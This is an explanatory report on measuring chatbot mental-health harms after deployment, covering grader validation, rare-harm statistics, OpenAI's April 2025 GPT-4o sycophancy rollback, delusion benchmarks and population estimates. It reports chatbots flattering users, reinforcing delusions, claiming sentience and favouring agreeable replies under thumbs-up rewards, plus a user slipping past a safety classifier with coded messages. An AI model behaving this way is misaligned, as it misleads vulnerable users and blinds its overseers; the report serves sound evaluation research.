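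That is convincing for these three psychiatrists, but the researchers chose them partly for their different specialties and theoretical orientations. Bentley's six clinicians agreed with each other far more, but they all worked for the same mental-health company, Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared culture may have inflated their agreement. Neither panel is a good basis for estimating how much clinicians in general would disagree.

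A more specific rubric could also have settled the argument about reminders. Under VERA-MH, a chatbot that fails to make clear that it is an AI gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Evaluators who dislike this rule can still apply it, so agreement would go up, but the difference in values would remain. A high kappa is not evidence that the rule is right. The developer has still chosen one clinical philosophy over another, and should record who chose it and why.

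Kappa can't distinguish these kinds of disagreement. In the example above, the 30 disputed conversations split 15 to 15, which looks like ordinary slips or uncertainty. If they had split 28 to 2, with the first evaluator almost always the harsher one, kappa would only rise from 0.48 to 0.50, but the lopsided split would suggest that the two were applying different standards.

When two evaluators label a conversation differently, the best check is to ask both for their reasons. Suppose a woman asked a chatbot for help with her resignation letter. If one evaluator missed the chatbot's last sentence, they will probably correct their label. But one evaluator may think the chatbot should have asked about her savings, while the other thinks that an adult who wants help with a letter should get it. The team can pick a rule for such disagreements about what a chatbot should do, but it should keep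 both original labels so that reviewers can see how often evaluators disagree.

### How closely graders match experts

Once people can apply a rubric consistently, a developer can have an automated grader (a model or classifier) apply it to more conversations than people could read. Developers usually check the grader by having it label conversations that people have already labelled, then comparing the labels.

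Reese's and Bentley's teams both did this with language models as graders. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, ran a similar check on real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the team works for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the grader's verdicts and recorded which ones contained signs of suicide risk or self-harm.

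| Study | Material | Agreement among people | Grader against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | 64 replies to invented messages from users with psychosis | kappa 0.80 | kappa 0.56 to 0.75 (three graders) |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations, most involving suicide risk | alpha 0.77 | alpha 0.77 to 0.82 (four graders) |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 real conversations | 97% raw agreement, on a separate set of flagged conversations | found 6 of 6 risky conversations, cleared 589 of 594 others |

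Alpha here is Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two raters. Some of Bentley's graders matched the clinicians' majority better than the clinicians matched each other, but this doesn't mean the graders are better than clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), which compares graders with the average of two experts, explains that a combined rating is easier to match because combining ratings evens out individual raters' quirks.

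The errors that matter most also don't show up in the overall figures. Bentley's graders caught only 77% to 85% of the cases in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall agreement but missed the most of these cases, so a developer that chose its grader by alpha alone would have chosen it.

In the psychosis study, a majority vote of the three graders matched people almost perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help (kappa 0.97), but much less well on whether it embellished a delusion (kappa 0.34). Embellishment is harder to define, and it can be dangerous. When one user message described enemies who wanted to steal the user's magical powers, a model suggested "a physical or metaphysical barrier" as protection. Reese and colleagues note that their raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so the human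 labels may also contain mistakes that a psychiatrist would have caught.

Other comparisons vary just as much. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies that report correlations between automated graders' scores and experts' scores. These range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69, and the low ones are mostly for open-ended counselling and complex clinical text.

Automated graders also don't err in a predictable direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four graders and two clinicians judged 50 answers, and all four graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician. The graders in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) were harsher than clinicians, scoring clinical safety 0.95 points lower on average. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction to its grader's results and has to measure the grader's errors on its own conversations.

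### Correcting the grader's count

Evaluators check an automated grader by measuring its sensitivity, the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless ones it does not flag. People label a calibration set of conversations as harmful or harmless, the grader labels the same set, and the evaluators count how often the grader matches the human labels in each group.

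The grader's flags are a mixture of real harm and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for automated graders. It works well for common problems. If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 20% of conversations, the corrected figure is also 20% (0.15 / 0.75), because the misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. If the specificity were actually 94%, the corrected figure would be 19%, so a small calibration error changes the estimate only slightly.

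For rare harms the same formula can fail completely. Suppose that on another service with ten million conversations a week, the grader flags 0.25% of them, or 25,000, and has a sensitivity of 80%. The answer then depends on tiny differences in specificity:

| Specificity | False alarms per week | Corrected prevalence | Harmful conversations per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | about 15,000 | 0.125% | about 12,500 |
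| 99.80% | about 20,000 | 0.063% | about 6,300 |
| 99.75% | 25,000 | 0 | 0 |

A change of 0.05 percentage points in the false alarm rate doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero, because that rate applies to almost all ten million conversations, whereas sensitivity applies only to the few thousand harmful ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about online content that breaks a platform's rules, where false positives account for more of the error as violations become rarer.

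Labeling more conversations makes the estimate of a grader's specificity more precise, but only slowly. People would have to label about 123,000 harmless conversations to estimate a specificity of 99.8% to within 0.025 percentage points with 95% confidence, which would take more than 6,000 hours at three minutes each. Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, uses a set with 94 negative examples, of which the grader got 91 right. With that specificity, any flag rate below 3.2% gives a negative estimate of prevalence, which the researchers round up to zero.

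The Ash figures show the same uncertainty on live traffic. In December 2025 the grader flagged 224 of 10,000 conversations for suicide risk or self-harm. Based on the 600 conversations that clinicians read, its specificity is estimated to be between 98.1% and 99.7%. Even if its sensitivity is 100%, the formula then gives between about 35 and about 195 conversations with such content. The sensitivity is also uncertain, because catching six cases out of six is compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

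For rare harms, evaluators can learn much more in the same hours by using stratified sampling. If they read 1,000 of the 25,000 flagged conversations and find 200 harmful ones, they can estimate that about 5,000 of the flags are correct, with a 95% range of roughly 4,400 to 5,600. They don't need to know the specificity to make this estimate.

Human evaluators still have to read unflagged conversations to estimate how much harm a grader missed, because it can miss most of it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer transactions that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one test it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

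A calibration can also go out of date. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration for a different model assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate on both models. Bentley's results give reason to doubt this. With GPT-4o as the grader, agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on conversations with Gemini 3. Each figure comes from 30 conversations, and the clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o, so its conversations may have been easier to judge. The same problem arises when a developer updates a chatbot. If the flag rate then falls, evaluators need new human labels before they can conclude that the update improved the chatbot.

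### Where people should spend their time

Some developers of evaluation tools would end routine human reading of transcripts. In *ProofAgent Harness*, Bousetouane (2026) describes an approach called "Human-on-the-Bridge", in which experts choose the goals, write the scoring rules and add test scenarios for specialised risks. Software then runs the tests, scores them and writes the report. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, argues that reviewing every transcript by hand is slow, expensive and inconsistent.

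He is right about the cost, and the agreement figures above support his point about consistency. A good ruling on a borderline case is also much more useful than a single label, because the grader can apply it to millions of conversations. People who read all day also get tired. But Bousetouane designed his system mainly for testing before release, when experts choose the scenarios. After release, users bring problems that the experts didn't write into the rubric.

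One Ash user explained a private code to the chatbot, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's safety classifier didn't react. A person who had read the earlier explanation would have been much more likely to understand the messages. Developers could add this example to the rubric only after somebody had found it.

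Auditing a grader also requires reading conversations directly, so the two proposals overlap. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and none of these studies tested different ways of dividing evaluators' time. Based on the arithmetic, a reasonable division would be for graders to do most of the labelling and for people to write the rulings, check a sample of the flagged conversations for false alarms, and check a random sample of the rest for misses. People should label conversations before they see the grader's verdict, as the clinicians who checked Ash did, because otherwise they may defer to it.

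Reviewing the 600 conversations in the Ash study would take one person 30 hours at three minutes each. The sample was large enough to show that failures to offer crisis help were probably rarer than 1 in 200 conversations, but it yielded only six risky conversations on which to test the grader's sensitivity.

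## How a risk nobody was testing for is noticed

Evaluators who work from a fixed rubric can record only the harms listed in it. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. If the chatbot responded with friendly questions, an evaluator using a self-harm rubric might check whether the user expressed a wish to hurt themselves and whether the chatbot supplied a method. Neither happened, so the exchange would enter the monthly count as harmless. OpenAI admitted that its first safeguards had prioritised acute self-harm, and that ChatGPT might miss the danger in such a message or subtly reinforce the belief.

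More evaluators wouldn't help, because they would all correctly answer no. An automated grader would give the same answers across millions of conversations. Rao and colleagues report that workshop attendees saw the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data is easiest to get, as a major challenge for monitoring.

### Where the first hints come from

The simplest way to notice such a risk is to include a blank box on the labelling form where evaluators can describe anything that bothered them. Suppose one evaluator writes that the chatbot agreed that a user had solved gravity, a problem the rubric doesn't cover. One such note is a curiosity, but if three evaluators write something similar within two weeks, the team has a signal, provided that somebody reads the notes together and has the authority to follow them up. One attendee at the NIST workshops said it was unclear what the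 plan is once someone detects an anomaly.

Notes cover only the conversations that evaluators read, so the team should also look for complaints that fit no existing category. When the problem is delusions, the complaint may well come from a relative. A single complaint rarely proves much, so someone has to compare many of them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes this argument with the example of VAERS, the US database of health problems that people report after vaccination. Its analysts look for patterns across many reports.

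Clinicians and journalists can find out what happened after the chat, for example that a man stopped sleeping, left his job or went to hospital. Their case reports are detailed enough to suggest how the harm happened but can't show how common it is.

Evaluators can also look for unexpected clusters in usage. Tools such as Clio group similar conversations without starting from a list of harms, so an analyst might find a cluster in which users ask the chatbot to confirm that it has become conscious. However, a rare harm may not produce enough conversations to form a cluster.

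### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A commentary, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called the company's early explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and is much more informative.

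It explains that OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover things such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

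Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of any one change.

Before release, the update went through several kinds of checks:

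- Offline tests, in which OpenAI runs the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired replies and their usage. They seemed to like it.
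- Expert testers chatted with the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody explicitly raised it during the hands-on testing. The testers' warning was vague, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company therefore had to weigh favourable metrics against a concern that nobody had measured. It went ahead with the release because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

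The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups and then took thumbs-ups in the trial as a sign that the model was better. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The testers' judgement didn't depend on those ratings, so it deserved more weight than such a vague judgement might seem to.

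OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't explain which signal led it to this conclusion, though in its first account it thanked everyone who had spoken up. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

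Sycophancy was a known risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research was not yet part of the process for approving a release.

OpenAI promised to change that process. It said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to the checks before release
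- treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch
- act on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise about qualitative warnings addresses the April failure most directly, because the testers' unease was the only result before release that indicated a problem. It will be hard to apply, though, because experienced testers may often feel that a new model is slightly off. OpenAI doesn't report how many earlier updates drew similar remarks and turned out fine, and without that number, nobody can tell how many good updates the new rule would delay.

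In August 2025 OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but gave no figure. Outside researchers have since measured sycophancy in newer models, using a test developed in response to the reports about delusions.

### How delusions became a category with a test

In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in an editorial that chatbots might trigger or sustain delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no cases, and PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis* recounts that he made up scenarios instead, such as a person who believes a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot. He then began to receive emails from users, relatives and journalists describing similar episodes.

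Soon after OpenAI explained its April 2025 update, Rolling Stone published accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and cited a Reddit thread on the subject. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* said this had been happening before the update, which made it much worse, and raised the question of how often it happened. A New York Times article about users who spiralled into delusions then prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written to inform policymakers and regulators.

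Østergaard, meanwhile, looked for a related risk. In *Chatbots and delusions* he proposed that chatbots might also worsen mania, by reinforcing an elated mood, keeping pace with racing thoughts, increasing hypersexuality or keeping people awake. He opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy, helped him write a flirtatious text to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value followed the planets.

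He concedes that this was one conversation, that he set out to prove a point, and that he may have led the chatbot on. The conversation therefore can't show how often chatbots do this. But it turned a hunch into a test that other people could repeat in an afternoon, with a different model or a less suggestive script. Evaluators can do the same with a strange note or complaint.

Doctors were also beginning to report better-documented cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* is one of the first clinical case reports to include the chats. The chatbot had reinterpreted a patient's symptoms as part of an AI-enhanced spiritual awakening. Østergaard and colleagues then searched thousands of Danish patient records and, according to Petrova (2026) in *AI and mental health*, found cases where a chatbot had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm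 or worsened eating disorders.

The first tests used invented conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduced a test with 16 cases, each 12 turns long, in which a simulated user gradually becomes more delusional. A model grades the chatbot on whether it confirms the delusion, helps with a harmful plan or offers a safety intervention. The test can reveal dangerous replies, but the people who write such cases have to guess how delusions develop in real conversations.

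Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, started from real conversations. They collected the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. Some participants answered a survey, some came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The team built its categories in several steps:

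1. Five researchers read samples from all the logs they had and three logs in full, and listed themes that struck them.
2. With a psychiatrist's guidance, they refined these themes and compared them with clinical questionnaires and diagnostic criteria for psychosis.
3. They and a language model labelled the same messages, looked at where the labels differed, and rewrote the definitions. They did this three times.
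4. They cut an initial 53 codes to 28, each with a description and examples of messages that do and don't fit.

The researchers then had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own (kappa 0.57), and the researchers agreed with one another only slightly better (0.61). A rubric for false beliefs might easily have left out several of the themes they coded, such as the chatbot's claims to be sentient, which appeared in 21% of its messages. The researchers found these themes because they read the logs before deciding what to count.

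Some of the same researchers turned this inventory into a test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which uses 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users to look for 16 chatbot behaviours. The model under test receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A second model judges whether the reply shows the behaviour being tested. The test then moves to the user's next message, but keeps the original chatbot's reply in the history instead of the new one.

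| Source of the replies | Sycophantic behaviour | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original conversations | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |

GPT-5.4 is much less likely than GPT-4o to take part in a delusion, but on sycophancy it has only returned to roughly the level of GPT-4 Turbo, which predates GPT-4o. Other companies' models range from 9.9% for a small Qwen model to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So outsiders can now compare models on sycophancy, and the comparison supports OpenAI's claim of progress since GPT-4o, at least in conversations like these.

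These percentages don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the team chose conversations in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. That selection also helps explain why GPT-4o did better on the retest than the original chatbots, most of which were also GPT-4o. The retest lacked ChatGPT's memory and system prompt, so it may understate the bad behavior users encounter. Another weakness is that *DelusionEval* uses GPT-5.1 as its judge, but the published agreement with human labels matches the figure for the Gemini model in the earlier study. GPT-5.1 may make different errors.

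A test of single replies also can't show how soon a chatbot recognises that something is wrong, or whether it continues to recognise it. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had four trained evaluators independently rate 449 "model-days" of responses. The evaluators recorded how far the model had recognised the problem, how confident its interpretation was and how it intervened. Sterna and colleagues conclude that evaluators should track all three over time.

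The new category's 16 behaviours come from a few English-speaking users who mostly talked to GPT-4o, so it may miss ways that a different model reinforces delusions. Evaluators who adopt this rubric still need the blank box to record behaviours it doesn't list.

### Reporting ratios and publicity

Once a problem has a name, a developer can count complaints about it. Suppose 30 of 2,000 complaints about a new version of a chatbot mention delusions, compared with 50 of 10,000 about the old version. The new version has fewer such complaints in total, but they make up a larger share:

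reporting ratio = (30 / 2,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 1.5% / 0.5% = 3

Drug-safety analysts call this the proportional reporting ratio. It is useful when they know how many reports a drug has received but not how many people took it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 3 here, since the 95% range is about 1.9 to 4.7. With a tenth as many complaints of every kind, the ratio would still be 3, but the range would run from about 0.7 to 12, and the team could conclude very little.

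Publicity could still explain a high ratio, even one with a narrow range. Suppose delusions are no more common with the new version, and that at the old rate, 10 of about 1,980 complaints would have mentioned them. A newspaper then runs a story about a man whose chatbot convinced him that he was a prophet. Other affected users and their relatives recognise the problem and become three times as likely to write in. The developer gets 30 such complaints out of 2,000, and the ratio is about 3 although the chatbot hasn't changed.

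The ratio can also rise because other complaints disappear. If half the complaints about the old version were about slow replies, and the new version is fast enough to eliminate those, the share that mentions delusions will double even if the number of complaints mentioning them stays the same.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to allow for uneven reporting. They compare a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system, so a fall in unrelated complaints doesn't affect the result. If the first share is β times the second, and the group files at most *b* times as many reports per case of harm as the population does on average, then

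true risk in the group / average risk ≥ β / *b*

In the paper's example, a group appears among the reports 1.75 times as often as its size would predict and overreports by at most 25%. Its true risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

A developer that knows how many people use each version can apply this to complaints about delusions. Suppose users of the new version are overrepresented among the complaints by a factor of 3. If publicity has at most doubled their reporting, their risk is at least 1.5 times the average. If publicity could have tripled their reporting, the lower bound falls to 1, and the complaints are not evidence of extra risk.

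The team can't work out *b* from the reports alone, so it needs other evidence. It can check whether the complaints began before the newspaper story, and whether complaints about the old version rose in the same weeks, as they should if publicity is the cause. Better still, evaluators can read randomly chosen conversations with both versions, without knowing which version produced each one. A newspaper story may change what some users write to the chatbot, but it shouldn't change how the chatbot replies to similar messages.

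A search of medical records can find only the cases that doctors wrote down. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 patients at a medical centre in Tennessee and found 28 whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. Doctors recorded 24 of these cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, at about four and a half times the earlier monthly rate. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain the rise, but more people were also using chatbots, and press reports may have led more doctors to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation.

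### False alarms from wide searches

A team that doesn't know what it is looking for may decide to test everything. Suppose an analyst compares this month's usage with last month's in 1,000 clusters of conversations, none of which has really changed. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm in each cluster, so about 50 will appear to have grown or shrunk. Some of these changes, such as a sudden rise in conversations about prophecy, will seem alarming, and the analyst can easily make up explanations for them.

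If there are also 20 clusters that really have grown, and the test detects 80% of them, the analyst gets about 66 alarms, of which 16 are real and 50 are false.

One solution is for the analyst to retest the 66 flagged clusters on conversations from the following month. About 5% of the 50 false alarms, or two or three, will be flagged again, along with about 13 of the 16 real changes. Most of the remaining alarms are then real, but the check takes a month and misses about three real changes. The analyst has to use new conversations, because the old ones would reproduce the same flukes, and has to keep the definition of each cluster fixed.

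Another solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts from each cluster's p-value, the probability of a change at least this large if nothing had really happened. To keep the rate at 10% across 1,020 clusters, the analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank *k* at which

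p-value ≤ (*k* / 1,020) × 0.10

The analyst then flags the clusters ranked 1 to *k*. If *k* is 12, the twelfth p-value must be no higher than about 0.0012, which is much stricter than 0.05. The Bonferroni correction is stricter still. It divides 0.05 by 1,020 and flags only p-values below about 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm under 5% but misses more of the real changes.

Repeated checks, like wide searches, make false alarms more likely. If a team tests one unchanged cluster on new data every week at the 5% level, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dai and colleagues correct for the number of groups they test and use tests that stay valid however often someone checks the results. On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, their method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that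 had first revealed this.

How strict the threshold should be depends on what the team does after an alarm. Reading ten conversations from each of the 66 flagged clusters, at three minutes per conversation, would take 33 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend on finding a serious harm early. But retraining a model because of 50 false alarms would be wasteful. A team can therefore use the loose threshold to choose what to read, and confirm a finding before changing the model. In an emergency it may have to act before it has confirmation, particularly if the remedy is easy to reverse. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its April 2025 update within days, without first publishing an estimate of how many users the update had harmed.

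## Measuring harm that builds up as people use AI

A chatbot can harm someone over several weeks without giving a reply that an evaluator would mark as wrong. Suppose a woman going through a separation asks a chatbot to check a text to her husband, and it suggests gentler wording. Over the next two months she opens forty more chats, asking whether to answer her sister, what to tell her manager and whether to accept an invitation. She follows the advice each time, and eventually she can't send a message without checking it with the chatbot first. An evaluator who reads any one of these chats would see ordinary, probably useful help.

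Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. In *Living with AI Companions*, they argue that risks can come from a pattern of use even when no single exchange is harmful. They think this is a problem for safeguards that look for dangerous content in one conversation at a time. To notice such a pattern, an evaluator would need to read a user's chats together and in order, and the team would have to decide what to count.

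### Messages, conversations and users

Suppose a small service has 1,000 users, ten of whom have become attached to the chatbot. In a month, each of the ten has 30 conversations of 40 messages, and 60 of those messages, spread over 20 of the conversations, show the attachment. The other 990 users each have ten conversations of ten messages. After the developer releases an update, the attached users write half as many messages that show attachment, spread over half as many conversations.

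| Share showing attachment | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1% | 1% |
| Conversations | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages | 0.54% | 0.27% |

The developer could truthfully report that the problem had halved or that it hadn't changed. The user rate better indicates how many people may need help, while the other two are better for noticing a change in the conversations. None of them shows how long anyone has been attached, because a person in their first week counts the same as one in their second year.

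Some patterns appear only when researchers keep each person's chats together. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compares people who scored at least 10 on the PHQ, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression, with people who scored lower. Mental health made up 5.7% of the higher scorers' conversations and 3.1% of the others'. The higher scorers also had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. Among people with at least six active months, the higher scorers had more months in which mental health took up over 5% of their use.

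These differences between groups are little help in judging any one person. The best attempt to predict from the histories who scored 10 or more had an AUROC of 0.591, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one higher scorer and one lower scorer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator with months of someone's chats would still be close to guessing whether that person was depressed.

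### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced its October 2025 update to GPT-5, it published weekly estimates for users and messages. More than 170 clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who have practised in 60 countries, had supported the work. These clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies from different models and commented on the company's approach.

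The estimates are percentages, so the table converts them to numbers of people using a figure of 800 million weekly users. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently given that figure.

| What the user's messages indicate | Users in a week | Approximate number of people | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
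| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person can show signs of more than one problem, so adding up the rows would overstate the total. In the suicide row, the user percentage covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message percentage also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

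The share of messages that show attachment is a fifth of the share of users who are attached. If attached users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show the attachment. If they sent five times as many, which is plausible for people who prefer ChatGPT to being with other people, about one in 25 would. Either way, an evaluator who read one of their messages at random would probably see nothing unusual.

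A weekly rate also doesn't determine the yearly total. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The first would mean lasting attachment in a small group, and the second would mean brief attachment in a large one. OpenAI would have to follow accounts over time to tell which is closer to the truth.

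The figures describe the state users appear to be in, not whether ChatGPT harmed them. For example, someone may mention a suicide plan and get an excellent reply. OpenAI also accepts some false positives and doesn't give error rates with the estimates.

MyJoyOnline reports that when the BBC asked about the number of people affected, OpenAI accepted that the small percentage amounts to a meaningful number. Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at the company until late 2024, argued in a New York Times essay the day after the announcement that OpenAI was giving in to competitive pressure and doing too little. According to Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens*, he also questioned Altman's claim that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. OpenAI's figures include an estimate of how much the replies improved but no earlier rate of distress or attachment,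 so they can't show whether users were any better off.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) doesn't add one either. It reports more than 900 million weekly users, which at the October rates would mean about 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million in each of the other groups. Nobody outside the company can check whether those rates still hold. OpenAI also said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In October it had already reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations. Such tests can find a chatbot whose safeguards weaken after a hundred messages, but they don't cover cases like the woman with forty short chats.

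### Why clinicians saw a smaller improvement

Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 replies found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's headline figure of 65% to 80%, which came from live traffic. Undesired replies fell by 39% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52% for suicide and self-harm, and 42% for emotional reliance.

The headline figures compare the new model with the GPT-5 version of August 15, using OpenAI's own rubrics. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, on conversations that OpenAI had picked for their difficulty.

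The use of GPT-4o as the older model probably doesn't explain the gap. Its reputation for sycophancy suggests it gave worse replies than the August version of GPT-5, and if so, the comparison with it should have made the improvement look bigger. Difficulty alone doesn't explain much either, because OpenAI's automated tests also used difficult conversations and showed falls of 61% to 94%. The remaining difference is who judged the replies. OpenAI trained the new model toward its own rubrics, so it would improve most when measured against them, and clinicians may have objected to things the rubrics don't cover. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would settle this.

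Disagreement among the clinicians could also have hidden part of the improvement. They agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. Suppose each clinician mislabels 14% of replies at random, so that two of them agree about 76% of the time. If undesired replies really fell from 50% to 10%, a cut of 80%, the clinicians would report a fall from 50% to about 21%, a cut of only 58%. Their disagreements probably weren't all random, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the lower figures don't prove that OpenAI's headline figure was inflated.

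### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for a broader kind of harm that includes the woman's loss of confidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment.

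They used Clio to study 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, a chatbot leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild reality distortion, while confirming a delusion counts as severe. The last column of the table gives the share of conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief or taken an action that didn't fit their values.

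| Potential harm | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a government plot against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user trusts only the chatbot's moral guidance | between 0.01% and 0.1% | none found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

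Severe reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. They also rated conditions that might make users easier to influence, and found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

The rates differ greatly between topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use. An influx of programmers would therefore lower the overall rate even if nothing changed for people asking about relationships.

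The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers could detect harm only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But a person who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot, and most users who adopted a false belief seemed to go on believing it.

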